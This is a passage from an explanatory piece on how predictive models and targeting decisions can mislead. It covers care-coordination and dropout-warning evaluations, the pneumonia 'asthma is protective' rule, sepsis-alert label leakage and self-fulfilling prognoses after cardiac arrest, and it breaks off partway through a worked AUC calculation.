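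Some Camden data did suggest that prompt follow-up works. Wiest, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Outcomes of a Citywide Campaign to Reduce Medicaid Hospital Readmissions*, studied 1,531 hospital discharges and found fewer readmissions among patients who saw a primary care provider within seven days. But patients who keep an appointment in their first week at home may be healthier or have more stable lives than those who don't, which could confound the comparison as frailty did in the home-visit example.

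The 2024 study compared follow-up visits between the randomized groups. The original trial had no data on the control group's office visits, so the researchers linked 561 participants to their Medicaid records. Within 14 days of discharge, 42.4% of the program group had visited a medical office, compared with 27.1% of the control group, an adjusted increase of 15.3 points. The program group's rate was still higher after a year, but its readmission rate was not significantly lower (a difference of −3.3 points, with an interval from −11.1 to 4.5), and emergency visits did not fall either.

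Finkelstein and colleagues conclude that coordinating care is not enough for patients with needs this complex, even when a program does it well. They point out that Camden's program raised early primary care visits by 15 points, compared with 12 for a program often cited as a success. This makes it harder to attribute Camden's results to poor implementation.

This does not show that prompt follow-up is useless. The program raised the share of patients who got an early visit by only about 15 percentage points, and more than half of the program group still had no office visit within two weeks. If an early visit cut a patient's chance of readmission by 20 percentage points, which would be a large effect, the overall rate would fall by only 3 points, too little for either analysis to detect reliably.

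The program may also have chosen the wrong patients. Finkelstein and colleagues note that many people with very high medical costs today will not have them in the future. Among those whose costs stay high, better care outside the hospital might prevent few of their admissions.

Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, looked for patients whom the program helped. They trained a model on the program group to predict who would engage with staff, using only information from before randomization. They then applied the model to both groups. Among the 20% of patients most likely to engage, 19.0% of those in the program returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 31.2% of those in the control group (adjusted odds ratio 0.52, interval 0.28 to 0.97). Within 180 days, the figures were 53.2% and 66.2%, a difference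 that could be due to chance.

These patients had fewer earlier admissions than the full sample (2.0 versus 2.7 on average) and were less likely to be homeless. But without the program they returned to hospital about as often as everyone else, so they were not a low-risk group. If the finding is real, patients' willingness and ability to engage with the program mattered more than their risk of readmission.

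This finding calls for caution because the subgroup had only 156 people and the researchers tested several outcomes in samples of several sizes. The model was also trained on the program patients' actual engagement, so it may have sorted them better than it sorted the controls, although the researchers took steps to limit this. Three of the five authors worked for the Coalition.

The Camden Coalition acknowledges on its *Randomized controlled trial* page that the program reached some patients much better than others. People with unstable housing, recent arrests or mental health and addiction problems were among the least likely to engage. The Coalition has since put more effort into connecting patients with permanent housing, legal services and treatment.

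### Whether people at the highest risk benefit most

The Camden trial was too small to compare different ways of choosing patients. Athey and colleagues had far more participants in their trials of financial-aid reminders, so they could estimate what would have happened if the college had reminded only half of the students. They used a causal forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits people into groups that respond differently to an intervention and then averages the results of thousands of splits. To avoid overstating how well any method worked, they tested each one on students whose data they had not used to fit it.

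| How to choose half of the students in 2017 | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| Least likely to file without a reminder | less than a third |
| At random | half |
| Largest effect according to the causal forest | 68% |
| Largest effect according to a simple model based on predicted filing | 75% |

Choosing the people least likely to file would have worked worse than choosing at random, while choosing those most likely to file anyway worked well. Both rules had seemed plausible, and the researchers learned which one worked only by running the experiment.

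The simple model in the last row assumes that a reminder adds the same amount, β, to every student's log-odds of filing:

log[P / (1 − P)] = α(x) + βt

P is the chance of filing, α(x) depends on the student's characteristics, and t is 1 for students who get reminders and 0 for the rest. A β of 0.25 raises a 37% chance to about 43%, roughly the average effect in 2017. It raises a 50% chance by about 6 points, but a 10% chance by only 2.5 points and a 90% chance by 2. The model reproduces the pattern in the trials, where students with moderate chances gained most. A stronger intervention, such as one that removed a serious obstacle, might help the least likely filers more.

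Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023), in *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach*, combined two trials that randomly assigned a total of 10,672 participants to a systolic blood pressure target below 120 mmHg or the usual target below 140. The stricter target reduced cardiovascular events over three years by an estimated 1.65 percentage points among people whose systolic pressure was 130 or higher, and by 9.36 points among people for whom a causal forest predicted any benefit.

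The average gain of 9.36 points is hard to believe. The researchers estimate that 78.9% of people at or above 130 benefited. If those people gained 9.36 points on average, the other 21.1% would have to lose about 27 points on average for the overall gain to be 1.65. Harm on that scale within three years is implausible. This calculation assumes that those who benefited gained about as much above the threshold as below it, but it suggests that the reported advantage is much too large. Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa call for further validation.

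There is also evidence for risk targeting for blood pressure. Physician's Weekly reported that, in a secondary analysis of SPRINT, one of the same two trials, people with a higher predicted risk of cardiovascular disease gained more from intensive treatment. Inoue (2025), in *The High-benefit Approach*, reports that the causal forest still did better when the team used cardiovascular risk scores in place of blood pressure. Both findings could be true, since risk can be a reasonable guide to benefit even if a direct estimate is better.

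The best people to target with an intervention can depend on the outcome it is meant to improve. Inoue describes two analyses of the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, which studied the effects of Medicaid coverage on low-income people. Coverage reduced depression most among older people who already had many physical or mental health problems, so targeting the sickest people would have worked well. For blood pressure, the people who benefited most had previously spent little or nothing on health care, so a program that used past spending to measure need would have put them last.

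Estimating benefit directly takes a lot of data. In trials simulated by Athey and colleagues, the simple model built on predicted filing beat the causal forest when effects varied only a little between students. The causal forest did even worse when the sample was halved, and it beat the simple model only when effects varied a great deal. An agency with a small trial may therefore do better to predict risk and use the trial to learn how benefit changes with risk.

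### Accurate dropout scores in Wisconsin

Identifying the right people achieves little unless they then get help that works. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a yearly prediction of each middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. Its Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, family income and school size, to label students as low, moderate or high risk.

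*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) checked the predictions for about 215,000 eighth graders. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. The scores were poorly calibrated, because students graduated more often than predicted, but they still ranked students fairly well (AUC 0.80).

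The calibration errors differed by race. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, White students had predicted graduation chances of around 35% and other students around 60%. Schools that first helped students with the lowest predicted chances would have reached White students before equally at-risk students of other races.

The researchers used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the labels helped students graduate. The state labeled students high risk if their predicted chance of graduating, plus a small margin for error, was below 78.5%. Students just above and just below this line are nearly alike, so a jump in graduation rates at the line should reflect the label. Among 1,888 students close to the line, the high-risk label raised graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6. Being labeled moderate rather than low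 risk added an estimated 2.2 points (interval −2.7 to 7.1).

An improvement of 5 points would be substantial, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the study cannot distinguish an improvement of that size from no effect. It also provides little evidence about students far from the line, who might respond differently to extra help.

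About two thirds of districts logged on to the system at least once a year, so failure to use it is at most part of the explanation. The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first, but Liu and colleagues note that it gave no firm instructions on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what schools did. A high-risk label might have led to tutoring in some schools and no action in others.

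Randomized trials of similar systems have also been disappointing. Perdomo and colleagues describe one in 73 schools with roughly 38,000 students. After a year, the early warning system had slightly reduced chronic absence but had no effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin did not need individual scores to direct its help. They trained one model on all the available information and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as budgets and average test scores. Among the 11% of students each model ranked most at risk, 61% of those identified by the full model graduated on time, compared with 68% of those identified by the simpler one. Both groups had room for improvement, so an intervention that raised each student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points would produce the same number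 of extra graduates in either group.

This argument depends on the assumption that help works equally well for anyone who isn't already very likely to graduate. The student-aid trials are a reason to test it. Targeting by school also misses struggling students in successful schools, but it allows measures that scores for individual students can't direct, such as smaller classes and better buildings. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news outlet, that targeting by school offers "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts.

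## Pneumonia and sepsis models that learned from treatment

In Camden and Wisconsin, researchers asked whether the help that followed a prediction worked. Medical records add a complication because they already include the effects of past care. A model fitted to these records can rate a dangerous condition as mild because doctors treated it well. It can also appear to predict an illness that doctors had already spotted.

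### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a research project based in Pittsburgh tried to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of predicting which patients would die. The data covered 14,199 adults, about 11% of whom died, from 78 US hospitals. The researchers fitted the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the rest. Of the 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

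One of the eight was a program that produced readable if-then rules, which Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the program learned from one of the project's datasets that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

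The rule described the records correctly. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls asking the project's doctors about it. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. But patients with asthma probably noticed breathing trouble early and came to hospital sooner, and doctors probably admitted them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than the average patient.

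That explanation was the doctors' judgment, and it may be incomplete. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* found that stable asthma was associated with lower mortality even among critically ill patients with severe sepsis (hazard ratio 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.97). Intensive care alone can't easily explain this, since the patients without asthma were critically ill too.

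A hospital that used the rule for triage would have sent patients with asthma home without the care that may have kept them alive. Suppose 8% of them die with intensive treatment and 25% would die at home. The records contain only the 8%, which is lower than the overall 11%. The model estimates P(death | asthma) under the care these patients usually get, but the decision depends on their risk of death if sent home, P(death | asthma, do(home)).

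More records of the same kind would not have helped, because everyone in the database had been in hospital. This is a case of selective labels, where outcomes are known only for people whom someone earlier chose to check, treat or investigate. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged that their program had learned to predict death in hospital. Cooper and colleagues stated the assumption they needed, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That is reasonable for an otherwise healthy 25-year-old, but it fails for anyone whose risk is low because of hospital care. They thought sending patients home at random would be unethical, and suggested randomizing doctors to work with or without the model instead.

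A follow-up study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), included patients treated at home. Doctors had admitted 59.2% of its 686 test patients, while its neural network would have admitted 42.6%. The researchers estimated that a similar reduction across US emergency departments would save about $1.5 billion a year. But 132 of the 394 patients whom the network would have sent home had been treated in hospital, and the estimate assumes that they would have done just as well at home. The study's figures imply that three of those 132 (2.3%) died or had a severe complication even with hospital care, compared with two (0.8%) of the 262 whom doctors treated at home and the network would also have sent home. These numbers are very small, but they don't support the assumption that the two groups were alike.

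The network looked more useful for identifying patients whom doctors should have admitted but didn't. Doctors had sent home 18 patients who would have been admitted based on its predictions, and three of them died or had a severe complication. The paper also cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which doctors who could see a model's mortality predictions used fewer hospital resources, without harm to patients. So such a model can help, at least when it informs doctors' decisions.

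### Why the neural network was not used

Neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one pneumonia dataset, they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, although on the dataset of 14,199 patients the advantage was only about 0.02. According to Caruana and colleagues, the researchers assumed the network had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without asthma patients. They were more worried about patterns they hadn't found. For example, if doctors also treated pregnant women aggressively, the network might have rated pregnancy as protective, and nobody could have seen this by inspecting the network.

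They therefore went ahead with logistic regression, in which each input has a visible weight. Asthma again came out as protective, but anyone could see its weight and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a model that was both accurate and readable. It predicts the probability of death, p, by adding up separate contributions:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

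Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each fᵢⱼ shows this for a pair of inputs, and doctors can view all of these functions as graphs. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression.

The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana adds heart disease. The reason is likely the same, as these patients may get more care and get it earlier. Caruana believes the neural network had also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. The rule-learning program had produced no rules about either condition, so deleting its asthma rule would have left those patterns in the network.

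Removing asthma from the inputs would not have solved the problem either, because wheezing was also an input and could have partly stood in for asthma, much as past costs stood in for race in Optum's algorithm. Caruana recommends keeping inputs like asthma in the model and correcting their graphs by hand.

Correcting a graph still requires outside knowledge, because the records don't show how dangerous asthma is without hospital care. Reviewers are also likely to notice only the patterns that contradict what they know. If good treatment had halved the apparent danger of cancer, the graph would still have shown cancer raising the risk, and probably nobody would have objected.

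For other purposes, the asthma pattern needs no correction. As Caruana points out, an insurer setting aside money for patients' future care wants to know how many will survive with the treatment they normally get.

The graph for blood urea nitrogen, a substance that builds up when the kidneys work poorly, showed a lower predicted risk for patients whose records contained no measurement. This suggests that doctors tended not to order the test for people who looked well, so a missing result reflected a doctor's opinion of the patient's health.

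### Epic's first sepsis model

Doctors' opinions matter even more in predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals. Early treatment improves survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that regularly recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis and could alert staff when the risk was high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

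In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an external validation of the model, a test at a hospital that had not supplied data for it. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that they found an AUC of 0.63. The model flagged 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the model's accuracy came from predictions made after doctors had begun to act. They examined 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's medical center between 2018 and 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis. For each stay, they took the highest score before each of three cutoffs and compared the results. The third cutoff was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that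 a doctor suspected sepsis.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until that point or the first such order, whichever came first | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model ranked patients no better than chance before doctors acted. In 85% of cases, doctors placed an order before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

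Antibiotics were among the model's inputs. When a doctor suspects sepsis and prescribes them, the prescription can raise the score without giving the doctor any new information. Researchers call this label leakage. Tests can reveal a doctor's suspicion in the same way. The AUC was 0.53 for scores recorded before a blood culture order, but 0.61 for scores recorded before an order for fluids, just below the 0.62 in the table.

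Leakage explains only part of the decline, because less is also known about a patient early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing assessments, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. By this rough comparison, more than half of the decline would have happened even if Epic's model had not used orders.

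Orders can help a manager plan how many beds to staff, but they are a poor basis for an alert meant to give doctors new information.

### The current Epic model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each health system fits it to its own patients. Its inputs still include medications and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so leakage remains possible. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 still used the original.

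In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When they counted only scores from before doctors' first relevant order, the new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When the model correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system. The new version is an improvement on the one that Kamran and colleagues studied.

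At a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, staff would still have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. The study also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site, because those patients met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival, before they had the blood count that the model needs for a reliable early score.

The sepsis label depends on what doctors do. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics, so it missed cases that nobody treated. The new alerts were live during the study and may have prompted some of those orders, which can make a deployed model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

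Timing is another weakness of the label. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis. An alert five hours before that point may therefore still be late, so the comparison with doctors' first orders is the more useful test.

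### Trials of sepsis alerts

An accurate alert can save lives only if it leads to earlier treatment. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which Epic's original model did not lead to earlier antibiotics. Most research does not test for this. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning alerts in emergency care, and only three measured what happened to patients in practice.

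Studies of sepsis alerts in general are encouraging. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies, including some of simpler alerts, and found a 19% lower risk of death with an alert system (risk ratio 0.81, interval 0.71 to 0.91). But in studies that didn't assign alerts at random, other changes could explain the difference. One of the best-known studies followed 590,736 patients in five hospitals that used a system called TREWS. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was lower when clinicians had confirmed the alert. Clinicians may confirm alerts sooner when the symptoms are clear or the ward is quiet, and either could affect survival.

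Randomized trials avoid this problem, and *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes two in emergency departments. In the first, with 598 sepsis patients, an alert appeared in the patient's record and went to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and the median time patients spent alive and out of hospital over the next 28 days rose from 22.5 to 24.1 days. In the second, in Thailand, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time fell only from 50 to 46 minutes.

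The strongest evidence on deaths comes from SCREEN, a trial on 45 wards in five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, describes a stepped-wedge design. The alert ran on every ward from the start but was hidden from staff. Every two months, the researchers made it visible on five more wards, in random order, until all 45 had it. A nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge each alert. In 2024, Arabi and colleagues reported that, after adjustment, patients on wards with visible alerts were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days (relative risk 0.85, interval 0.77 to 0.93).

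In a stepped-wedge trial, most patients with alerts come later than most patients without them, so the analysis has to adjust for changes over time. These changes were large in SCREEN because some wards took COVID-19 patients during the trial, as its *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* notes.

SCREEN found fewer deaths with an alert based on qSOFA, a simple score that uses breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, so better prediction does not explain the result. The model in the Thai trial had an AUC of 0.93 and clearly outperformed qSOFA, yet it barely changed the typical time to treatment. Doctors there already typically gave antibiotics within 50 minutes, which left little to gain. In the trial with the pharmacist, patients had been waiting three hours. The alerts in that trial and in SCREEN also went to particular people whose job was to respond.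 The studies differ in too many ways to isolate what mattered most, but a hospital considering an alert should find out how long its sepsis patients now wait for treatment and who would act on the warning. Wong and colleagues did not study whether Epic's current model reduces deaths.

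## Predictions of death after cardiac arrest

Treatment made asthma look harmless in the pneumonia records, and it can also distort predictions of death after a cardiac arrest. If doctors end treatment because they predict that a patient will die, the patient's death can make the prediction look correct. This is a self-fulfilling prediction, meaning one that leads to actions that make the predicted outcome more likely.

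### How a prognosis can confirm itself

A cardiac arrest cuts off the brain's blood supply. Many patients remain in a coma after doctors restart the heart, and nobody knows at first how badly the brain is injured. Doctors check whether the pupils react to light and whether the eyes react to touch. They record the brain's electrical activity (an EEG) and test whether an electric pulse to a nerve in the arm produces a response in the brain. They also measure neuron-specific enolase (NSE), a protein that damaged nerve cells release into the blood.

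If the results are bad, doctors and relatives may decide to withdraw life support, such as a ventilator. *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that most deaths among patients who stay unconscious in intensive care follow such a decision. This is often reasonable, since many people would not want to be kept alive with severe brain damage. But once life support ends, nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered.

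Suppose a test marks 100 comatose patients as hopeless, and 10 of them would in fact recover with continued treatment. If doctors keep treating all 100, the ten recoveries reveal the test's errors. If doctors withdraw treatment from 80 of them at random, only about two recover, and the test seems 98% accurate. If they withdraw it from everyone, the test seems perfect. With q for the share of these patients who would recover and w for the share who lose treatment, the share who are seen to recover is

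q(1 − w),

which is zero when w is 1, whatever the value of q.

Real studies have come close to this extreme. *Serum neuron-specific enolase as predictor of outcome in comatose cardiac-arrest survivors* examined how well NSE predicted the outcomes of 97 patients. In that study, 93% of the deaths followed a decision to withdraw treatment, and the researchers counted these deaths as poor outcomes. In *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication*, doctors withdrew treatment from 69 patients because of a poor neurological prognosis, and 68 of them died in hospital. Because these patients died after treatment was withdrawn, their deaths provide almost no evidence of whether the prognoses were right.

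Some of these patients would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. The two look the same in hospital records, so doctors can't learn how accurate their predictions are from either kind.

### Expert reviews of patients who died

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked specialists what would have happened if treatment had continued. The study used a registry of 2,391 patients at one US center who were comatose after a cardiac arrest between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 woke up and left hospital alive. Another 340 were brain-dead or left hospital still unresponsive.

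It was uncertain whether the remaining 1,431 patients could have recovered. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because of a poor neurological prognosis, and 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers included the 564 in this uncertain group because doctors might have held back treatments such as dialysis from patients they considered hopeless. The rate of good outcomes in the registry would be 26% if none of the 1,431 could have recovered and 86% if all of them could have.

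To narrow this range, 38 international experts reviewed the cases by video in groups of three or four. They saw the brain scans and EEGs and could ask questions about the medical record. Each expert then independently estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive with continued treatment.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert thought so | Every expert thought so |
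|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (63.8%) | 227 patients (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 patients (31.0%) | 70 patients (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 patients (14.2%) | 18 patients (1.3%) |

The 63.8% figure depends on the most optimistic person in each group, so larger groups would probably have produced a higher figure. The median estimate was below 1%. A family could reasonably choose to end treatment when the chance of recovery is 1% or even 5%. Elmer and colleagues do not judge the individual decisions. Their results show that doctors often ended treatment, or patients died, in cases where specialists disagreed about whether there was any realistic hope.

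The study can't show how many patients would have recovered, because it relied on experts' estimates. The researchers included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts, and the experts typically gave them a better than even chance. This shows that experts can recognize promising patients, but not that they can tell a 0.5% chance from a 5% one. The experts also knew that the 1,431 patients had died, which may have lowered their estimates. And they had learned to judge such cases partly from patients who died after doctors withdrew treatment.

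The timing of decisions is also concerning. Half of the withdrawals for neurological reasons happened within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, but a quarter of the patients with good outcomes took at least 91 hours to wake.

### Patients whose treatment continued

A more direct test is to follow patients who stay on life support. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues did this in eight German hospitals and reported the results in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (2026). They enrolled patients who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest and excluded anyone whose life support was withdrawn within four weeks. A year later, 33 of the remaining 101 patients had a good outcome, defined as anything from full recovery to moderate disability. Forty-three of the other 68 had died.

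The researchers checked four markers: missing eye reflexes, a severely abnormal EEG, no brain response to the nerve pulse, and a high level of NSE. In the first two weeks, 16 patients had at least two unfavorable markers. None of them had a good outcome, so there were no false positives (patients who recovered despite a bad test result).

With only 16 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the recovery rate runs from 0 to about 21%. Even if 20% of such patients could recover, a group of this size would include no recoveries about 3% of the time. Relying on two unfavorable markers would also miss most patients with poor outcomes, since fewer than a quarter of them had both.

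The markers were less reliable in the first week than in the second. Of the 15 patients with two or more unfavorable markers in the first week, one recovered, and that patient had none by the second week. Of the 18 patients with exactly one in the first week, five recovered. Waiting also let doctors observe patients' behavior, and adding each patient's best score on a coma scale during the first two weeks raised the AUC for predicting a poor outcome from 0.888 to 0.925.

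The study left out 39 patients because doctors had withdrawn their life support within four weeks. If any of them could have recovered despite bad test results, the study could not have counted them as false positives. Goetze and colleagues argue that few could have, because the excluded patients' test results were at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly on continued treatment. They also fitted a model to the 74 included patients with complete data. Under this model, 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data had at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome.

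This argument assumes that the markers mean the same thing in both groups, which is hard to check because the groups overlapped little. For example, 48% of the excluded patients had no brain response to the nerve pulse, compared with only three of the 61 included patients who had usable results from the first two weeks.

Decisions to continue or withdraw life support depend on more than test results. Abboud, Jutras and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, reviewed 81 studies of severe brain injury and found that doctors and families withdrew treatment more often from older patients and, mostly in US studies, from White patients. Families' wishes and hospitals' practices also affected these decisions. Few of the studies concerned cardiac arrest, but similar influences probably affected who stayed in the German study. If doctors kept treating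 some patients because they saw hopeful signs, those patients should have been more likely to recover, which makes the absence of false positives more impressive.

However, the doctors in the German study knew the test results, and the researchers did not systematically record decisions to limit care after the first four weeks. Some of the later deaths could therefore still have resulted from doctors limiting care because of the test results.

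### Comparison with hospitals that rarely withdraw treatment

Doctors in South Korea and parts of Italy rarely withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest. Lagebrant and colleagues used this fact to estimate what would have happened to patients elsewhere if doctors had kept them on life support. They started with 497 patients from two international trials whose life support was withdrawn for neurological reasons more than 72 hours after the arrest. They then looked for similar patients in a Korean and an Italian study who had stayed on life support.

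They matched patients on a propensity score, an estimate of how likely doctors were to withdraw treatment from someone, given factors such as age, heart rhythm and test results. Matched patients also had to meet the same number of the unfavorable criteria in European guidelines. The table shows how many had a good outcome after six months, meaning they could manage basic daily activities on their own.

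| Matched patients | Treatment withdrawn | Treatment continued |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more unfavorable criteria, Korean match | 0 of 133 | 0 of 133 |
| Two or more unfavorable criteria, Italian match | 0 of 69 | 0 of 69 |
| Any number of criteria, Korean match | 1 of 298 (0.3%) | 55 of 298 (18%) |
| Any number of criteria, Italian match | 0 of 166 | 43 of 166 (26%) |

Lagebrant and colleagues conclude that doctors run a negligible risk of a self-fulfilling prediction when a patient meets two or more criteria. Counting unmatched patients too, 413 people in the Korean and Italian groups met at least two criteria, and none had a good outcome. This is much stronger evidence than the 16 German patients provide. The 95% confidence interval for the 413 patients' chance of a good outcome runs from 0 to about 0.9%.

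All the recoveries on continued treatment were among patients who met no more than one criterion. About half of the Korean matches met two or more criteria, and none of those patients recovered, so the 55 recoveries came from the other 148 patients, a rate of 37%. The same calculation for the Italian matches gives 43 of 94, or 46%. The paper's abstract gives 18% to 26% as the rate for patients who met no more than one criterion, but its table shows that those percentages cover all matched patients.

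Those rates may overstate how many patients lost a chance to recover. Doctors may have withdrawn treatment from patients who were sicker in ways the records did not capture, and the Italian comparison could not account for patients' other illnesses. Still, 39% of the withdrawals in the two trials involved patients with fewer than two recorded unfavorable criteria, and unrecorded illness would have to differ greatly between the groups to explain a gap of 18 percentage points or more.

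The findings from Elmer's experts and the German markers are therefore compatible. Two or more unfavorable markers seem to identify patients with almost no chance of regaining independence, but doctors also end treatment when the evidence is weaker. Some current research protocols are meant to limit this. In the STEPCARE trial, doctors should not withdraw life support for a poor neurological prognosis alone within 72 hours of the arrest, according to *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*. A waiting period prevents the earliest mistakes, but all 497 withdrawals that Lagebrant and colleagues studied came after 72 hours.

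Whether a prediction is correct also depends on how researchers define a good outcome. Among matched patients with two or more unfavorable criteria, 15% of the Korean patients and 25% of the Italian patients survived with severe disability. All of the matched patients whose doctors withdrew treatment died. A prediction of "no independent recovery" was right for these patients, but a prediction of death would have been partly self-fulfilling. Elmer and colleagues counted patients who were awake but dependent on others as having recovered, which is one reason their experts saw a chance of recovery more often.

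### A harmful model whose accuracy improves

A statistical model trained on such records can learn to link patients' condition to death when they died because doctors stopped treating them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This would reduce the problem, but the model would learn mainly from patients whose treatment continued, who may differ from those whose treatment was stopped, as they did in the German study.

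Using a model can also create the problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. If the model predicts a lower chance for people who have had stem-cell transplants, they lose a treatment that might have saved them, and fewer of them survive. If ECMO later improves enough to help them, nobody at the hospital will notice, because none of them receive it.

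It might seem that staff could catch such harm by monitoring the model's accuracy. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that this can fail. They consider a model f that predicts an outcome from one yes-or-no feature x. Before the model arrives, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only people whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold λ:

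π_f(x) = 1 if f(x) > λ, and 0 otherwise.

Here π_f is the new treatment policy, and π₀ is the old one. The researchers call a model harmful if a group of patients does worse under π_f than under π₀. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises:

AUC(π_f) ≥ AUC(π₀).

This is narrower and more technical than the usual meaning, because it concerns how well the model ranks patients after doctors start using it.

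The main example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a medical center decides to give it only to the patients who a model predicts will live longest. People with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiotherapy, so the center stops treating the people it was helping.

Suppose 1,000 patients have fast-growing tumors and 1,000 have slow-growing ones. Among those with fast-growing tumors, 40% survive for six months with treatment and 20% survive without it. Among those with slow-growing tumors, 70% survive either way.

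| | Survivors when everyone is treated | Survivors when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumors | 400 (40%) | 200 (20%) |
| Slow-growing tumors | 700 (70%) | 700 (70%) |
| Everyone | 1,100 (55%) | 900 (45%) |
| Model's AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

With only two groups, the AUC is the average of two shares, as van Amsterdam and colleagues show in their proof. One is the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumors, and the other is the share of those who died who had fast-growing tumors. Before and after the change, this gives

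(700/1,100 + 600/900) / 2 ≈ 0.65

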